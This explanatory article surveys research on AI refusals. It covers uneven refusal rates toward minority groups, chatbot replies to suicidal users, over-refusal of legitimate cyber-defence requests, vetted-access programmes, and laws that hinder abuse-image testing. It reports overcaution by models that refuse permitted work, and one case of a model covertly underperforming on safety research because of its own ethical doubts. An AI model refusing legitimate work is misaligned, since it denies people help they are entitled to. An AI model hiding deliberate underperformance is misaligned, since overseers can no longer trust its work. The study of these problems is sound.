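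The researchers call the unevenness a bias, and it does leave some people exposed. But it mostly favours the people whom safety training aims to protect, so it is weak evidence that the training hurts them. The researchers took the prompts from a mostly machine-written collection, so real attackers may ask differently.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 downloadable models, most of them small and none newer than early 2025. They concluded that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures do not support so general a claim. Airavata, an Indian model, complied with 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% of all hostile prompts. No other model clearly did worst on that group. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 0.05% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities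 and 0.59% of those about Jewish people. Four models complied most often with hostile prompts about women, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

In 2023, Mistral's model with the safety system prompt refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but readily justified it against transgender and disabled people. This evidence comes from a handful of questions to one model.

### Harmless remarks about minorities

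When a model refuses harmless prompts, it burdens members of the group its filters are meant to protect. Xu and colleagues cited an early case, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Al Hasan and Biswas found a milder form of the problem in newer models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a large collection of machine-written statements about 13 groups. It refused 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

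Comparing refusal rates between groups can mislead if a test contains a larger share of hostile prompts about one group than another. Suppose a model refuses half of all hostile prompts and a tenth of all harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If 60% of the prompts about one group are hostile, the model refuses 34% of them (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%). If 40% of the prompts about another group are hostile, it refuses 26%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts in the test.

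Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by recalculating each group's rate as if every group had the same mixture. The correction was small, changing no group's refusal rate by more than 1.2 percentage points in their full table, although their text gives a larger figure for one model. The mixture also can't explain the results for Jewish and Latino people, because those rates count only harmless prompts.

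Refusal rates vary between models. Qwen-2.5-7B, a Chinese model of about the same size, refused 3.3% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts, while Airavata refused half.

### The cost of complying

A model that never refused would be worse for many of the same groups. Without its safety prompt, the Mistral model answered most of XSTest's unsafe questions, in some cases explaining how to self-harm or violently assault someone. With the prompt, it still argued for discrimination against transgender and disabled people. One DeepSeek model listed benefits when asked why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them.

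Al Hasan and Biswas measured both mistakes on OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 harmless requests that look risky and 655 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Some developers have evidently found ways to make both mistakes rare, so a model can be safe without refusing many safe questions. But comparing developers does not show what happens when a developer makes an existing model stricter. In the 2023 tests of Mistral and Llama 2, the safety prompt increased refusals of both safe and unsafe questions.

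The figures for harm are also less reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models to classify the answers. The two models' labels matched almost perfectly for refusals but often differed for harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.1% of ToxiGen's hostile prompts according to one model's labels and 1.1% according to the other's. A developer can therefore measure needless refusals more precisely than the harm that refusals prevent.

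### Real users

Most of these tests use prompts that researchers or machines wrote to be difficult. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, offers a partial check. The guard model that wrongly flagged 4.0% of XSTest's safe questions did the same to 5.3% of the safe requests in ToxicChat. Because harmful requests were rare, 43% of the requests it flagged were harmless. A version trained on ToxicChat wrongly flagged only 1.4% of the safe requests, but it missed 14.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 9.4% for the original model.

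Neither these conversations nor the benchmarks show who the users were. A benchmark can show that a model refuses harmless prompts about Jewish people twice as often as other harmless prompts, but not how often Jewish users write such prompts, which also affects how many refusals each of them gets. Companies that run chatbots could study this in their own records, but they would first have to infer which users were Jewish.

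## AI safety limits for people in crisis and for people who protect others

A needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes of a user's time. It can do much more harm when the user is thinking of suicide, or is trying to stop a hacker or a child abuser. Developers limit what their models will do on these subjects because they are dangerous, but the people with the best reasons to raise them are often the people the limits are meant to protect, or people who protect others.

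### What happens when a user mentions suicide

Some services look for signs of danger by running a classifier on every message, while others rely on the chatbot, which its developer has trained to notice them. Services also respond to these signs differently. By October 2024 Character.AI, the companion service that Sewell Setzer had used, showed a pop-up with a crisis line when a user typed certain phrases about self-harm. Other chatbots put a crisis line's number in an ordinary reply. In September 2025 OpenAI began passing conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons at more length before it answers. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in cases of persistent abuse, but instructed them not to use it when a user might be in danger.

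Words are a crude proxy for danger, because a novelist, a widow or someone quoting a song may type a phrase that sets off a pop-up. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that caught 95% of those 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1.14 million people in danger and about 8 million who were not, so about seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

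Showing a phone number to eight million people who don't need it does little harm, but ending their conversations would do more, especially to the widow. A trigger accurate enough for a pop-up may therefore be far too inaccurate for anything more drastic.

### Users who felt shut out

In an early interview study, *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals et al., 2024), most participants found chatbots understanding, patient and always available, and a 24-year-old American said that talking to one felt safer than talking to friends or therapists. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, some because they could not reach a professional and others because they feared burdening the people around them. When a chatbot refers these users elsewhere, it directs them to help they have already tried or ruled out.

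*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects users' accounts of safety measures interrupting such conversations. Users called the scripted replies "unpleasant", "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and some felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper argues that an abrupt ending can leave a severely distressed person alone and increase the physical danger that the refusal was meant to reduce. The interviews are good evidence that people felt rejected, but the increase in danger is a plausible hypothesis.

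For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals, and showed the professionals six refusals found online. They acknowledged that their collection was mostly bad experiences, because people seldom post about a refusal that went well. The collection therefore can't show how often refusals hurt or help people.

### Users who died after long conversations

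A chatbot can also do harm by continuing a conversation. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* warns that chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, and that this tendency, combined with weak safeguards, may have contributed to a teenager's suicide. In a lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, his mother alleged that Character.AI's characters kept up an intimate relationship with him after he told them about suicidal thoughts. Adam Raine's parents alleged in a lawsuit over his death that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as he did and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

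OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This and the complaint's account could both be true, and if so, the case is strong evidence that a referral is not enough when the rest of the conversation undermines it. But each side wrote its filing to win, and neither filing shows what would have happened if the chatbot had stopped replying.

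On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. It sent some conversations to a different model, introduced parental controls that can alert a parent to signs of acute distress, and retrained its main model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. By October 2025 it reported that the share of replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80% across several sensitive subjects, though it had set the standards and measured the results itself. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families.

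Legislators have increased the pressure on chatbot companies. According to the law firm Wiggin, a British Act of 2026 makes it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain forbidden content, and lets ministers make further rules to reduce the harm chatbots do. Legal pressure of this kind mostly favours restriction, because a family can show a court what a chatbot wrote to their child, but there is no transcript of what happens after a chatbot cuts off a lonely person and that person gives up. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the cut-off, much as Craigslist closed its personal ads in 2018.

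### What chatbots do when the user refuses help

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Legislators presumably want these users to get help, and a referral is an easily checked proxy for that. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well referrals match that goal by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, then asked to talk about medieval history.

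All 17 chatbots followed the California rule. In 99.7% of the conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, nearly always naming a specific service such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed after the user refused help. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

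In one exchange with the older Claude Opus 5, the user declined the crisis lines and said they would rather keep talking. It answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply dropped the referral but still asked whether the user was safe, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply at this stage. But the chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. That worries the researchers, because courses for ordinary people on responding to a suicidal friend teach them to connect the friend to help and to avoid becoming the main source of support themselves.

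Persistence alone was not much better. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash brought the referral up again in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also persistent, asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies. Of the 8,818 replies that urged a reluctant user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user. A person who fears the cost of a therapist, or whose last call to a crisis line went badly, has a particular obstacle that someone could help to remove, and repeating the crisis line's number does not address it.

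How long a chatbot persisted with its recommendation depended more on which chatbot it was than on the severity of the disclosure. Chatbots repeated the recommendation through an average of 1.26 more refusals when users said they intended to act than when users only wished they were dead. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two consecutive versions, the newer one stopped repeating the recommendation sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. They could not tell why. Developers may have been responding to complaints about scripted hotline messages, but the study has no evidence on that.

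The test has limits. The simulated user had no age or history and refused in the same words every time. The researchers also queried the models directly, without the instructions and extra safety layers that a consumer app may add. Above all, they measured what chatbots wrote, not whether anybody got help. Evidence from other settings gives little reason to assume that referrals lead to help. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour. Companies could learn more from their own records, for instance by randomly varying how a chatbot responds to a refusal and counting how many users then tap the crisis line's number. Until somebody does this, we won't know whether Gemini's insistence or Claude's companionship serves a suicidal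 person better.

### Defenders whose questions look like attacks

Security workers face a different problem because their ordinary work uses many of the same terms as crime. Someone removing a malicious program from a network has to understand how it hides, and an attacker who wants to copy the program will ask about that too.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests for help with cyber defense. The 2,390 requests came from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of them were legitimate, so any refusal was a mistake. Vague answers and advice to consult a professional also counted as refusals.

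| Requests from defenders | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Containing no such word | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user was authorised | 21.8% |
| Not stating it | 11.6% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| About reading activity logs | 0% |

The researchers stress that refusal rates differed 2.72-fold between requests with and without a suspicious word. By their figures, though, only about one request in 20 contained such a word, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause. The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program given only whether a request contained a suspicious word or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where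 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in general, which would be harder to fix than a word filter.

Models refused more often when users claimed authorisation. When the researchers reworded the refused group's tasks without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself probably increased refusals. There is some reason to distrust the claim, since anyone can make it and attackers do. But ignoring it would be enough, and would leave honest defenders no worse off than if they had said nothing. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation, appears to rest on only about ten requests.

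Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the study classes as safety-focused, refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, and current models may behave quite differently. The study contains no hostile requests, so it can't show whether the model that refused most also stopped the most attacks.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden only defenders, because attackers can use models without safeguards. The burden grows if companies use autonomous agents for defence. A person can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail and leave the system exposed. The argument is weaker if safeguarded models are much better than the alternatives. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a hacking campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which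 the attackers used Anthropic's Claude model, evidently because they thought a leading commercial product was worth the trouble despite its safeguards.

### Judging the request or vetting the person

*A Content-Based Framework* proposes scoring each request on five properties. Two estimate harm (how much the answer would contribute to an attack and how much damage that attack could do), and two estimate benefit (how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users ask for it). The fifth is technical difficulty, which affects both harm and benefit. A question about reading logs would score high on benefit and low on harm, whatever words it contained. A developer who used the scheme would also have to write down why a request is forbidden, so customers could dispute the reason.

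Scoring requests cannot distinguish between two people who send the same one. Suppose 10,000 people ask how a certain malicious program hides itself, 9,900 to remove it and 100 to imitate it. A developer can answer everyone, refuse everyone, or answer only people who have proved who they are. Suppose 6,000 of the defenders and five of the attackers pass the identity checks.

| Policy | Defenders helped | Defenders refused | Attackers helped |
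|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,900 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Answer verified users | 6,000 | 3,900 | 5 |

Vetting is clearly better than refusing everyone, unless the five attackers it lets through are exceptionally dangerous. Compared with answering everyone, vetting denies help to 95 attackers but also refuses 3,900 defenders. That is worthwhile if helping one attacker does more than 41 times as much harm as refusing one defender (3,900 ÷ 95). The ratio is probably lower than that for a routine question and higher for working attack code against a hospital. The two repairs therefore work best together, with the content of a request determining whether the person must prove their identity.

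In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and to monitor how they used the tools. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less.

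OpenAI grants access in tiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, approved uses include security education, defensive programming and responsible research into software weaknesses. Customers who verify themselves as defenders can request broader access, but OpenAI offered the permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for identification and a professional reason, and OpenAI concedes there that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

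Anthropic started more narrowly. In April 2026, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to a chosen group of technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Individual security professionals could apply to a separate verification programme for wider use of a less powerful model. Choosing the members makes it much harder for an attacker to get in than open applications would, but it also favours organisations that Anthropic has heard of. Some members make products that run on millions of computers, so people outside the scheme still benefit when those members repair faults.

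AI models can also refuse to help people who test AI systems. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the research. Independent testers had already complained about companies' terms of service, which usually forbid users to provoke harmful output. Testers have to do this to find faults, so *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called for legal protection for researchers who test in good faith.

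### When testing for abuse images is a crime

Criminal law obstructs one kind of safety test. Developers need to know whether an image model can produce sexual images of children, and the direct way to find out is to prompt it to make one. In the United States, deliberately generating such an image is a crime even if the tester intends to fix the model. The German offence also ignored motive when it caught parents and teachers who had forwarded an image as a warning.

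In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection charity Thorn, describe what developers, hotlines and police in the United States may do with abuse images. Developers may compare their data with digital fingerprints of known images, but generally may not hold the images, train a detector on them or generate new ones. Reporting hotlines may hold the images but may not test what an image generator can produce. Police are allowed to do all of these things but may lack the money or expertise. The researchers call the restrictions "ethical and necessary", but argue that safety researchers' usual methods assume a freedom that nobody in this field has.

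Developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins or skip the test. In one study using stand-ins, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate photographs of blond people and of people in glasses. The models could then depict blond people in glasses, a combination missing from the training data. In related work, a model could still depict a child in glasses after researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from its training data. Because a model may combine things it learned separately, deleting abuse images from its training data does not guarantee that it can't produce new ones. But a company can't learn from these results whether its own product is safe.

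The need for better tests is growing. The IWF found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But some offenders adapt freely available models on their own computers, and tests by companies whose services they don't use won't stop them.

### Authorised testers in Britain

The British government decided to permit testing of whether AI models can produce child abuse images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from running such tests, or exposed them to serious legal risk, so developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed. His amendments to a crime bill let ministers create a legal defence for people they authorise. They also extended the defence to testing for grooming advice, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without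 consent, which mostly target women. Ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* in April 2026. The Act also makes it an offence to make or possess an image generator adapted to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Without a defence, a charity that studied one of these programs to help police recognise its output would risk committing the offence. The Act protects people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, as well as the intelligence agencies and the regulator, Ofcom. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in May, explains that a minister may permit other organisations to hold such programs for purposes such as testing.

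This is much narrower than a general exemption for good motives. The narrow scope makes sense because an offender could easily claim to be a researcher. It is also slower, because ministers must make regulations before they can authorise anyone, and the image-generator offence was not in force when the Act became law. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners said more was needed. One evident gap is that the permission does not require careless developers to test.

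### The American deadlock

The United States has no federal protection for testers. Arkansas and some other states exempt them from state law, but the stricter federal law still applies. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes the proposals of Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a report based on 52 interviews with platform staff, police, teachers and others. Pfefferkorn would prefer a short, narrow Act of Congress. The Justice Department could instead announce that it will not prosecute genuine testers, as it did in 2022 for security researchers who probe computer systems in good faith. However, a later administration could withdraw that promise, and a company that had relied on it would have no legal defence.

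The existing rules also slow child-protection workers down. Thorn's engineers build software that detects abuse images, but they can't look at the images. When a detector performs badly, they have to wait for comments from partners who are legally allowed to see its mistakes. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that they would test image models more if they knew which parts of the work were legally risky.

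The main argument against exempting safety testers is that an offender could pose as one and use the exemption as a cover for making abuse images. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. A second obstacle is that some members of Congress see any protection for testers as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. That suspicion has some basis. The blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, on Pixel Envy, agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has much interest in making its model safer. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would encourage companies to screen their training data for abuse images, according to Senator Cornyn's office, but the experiments with glasses suggest that screening can't determine what a model produces.

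### Who has no credentials to show

Vetting shifts wrongful refusals onto people who can't prove what they do. The 2,390 requests that Campbell and colleagues studied came from students, who can't easily give the professional reason that OpenAI's form asks for. Neither can a volunteer who maintains free software at night. Vetting also fails a school's only computer technician on the morning of an attack, who has no time to wait for approval. A large bank with its own security staff will pass easily, though it needs the help least. Identity checks also exclude people without identity documents and deter those with reasons to hide their names, such as a dissident defending a newspaper's website against the government.

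Limiting immunity for abuse-image tests to companies' staff and contractors would leave out independent researchers. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University, who told Mithani about one of the experiments with glasses, works for no AI company, and neither do the Carnegie Mellon researchers who wrote with Thorn. Kale and colleagues ask for a route open to vetted institutions, which could cover universities. It would still exclude freelance investigators. That may be right in this field, since someone posing as a tester could do great harm and few freelancers need to generate the images. Excluding them is harder to justify in computer security, where most questions are routine and small organisations do much of the defending.

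A therapist could get franker answers about a patient by proving a qualification, but a suicidal user has no document that shows what kind of reply would help. Developers can help these users only by improving how the chatbot judges the conversation, including how it responds after someone has declined to contact a crisis line.
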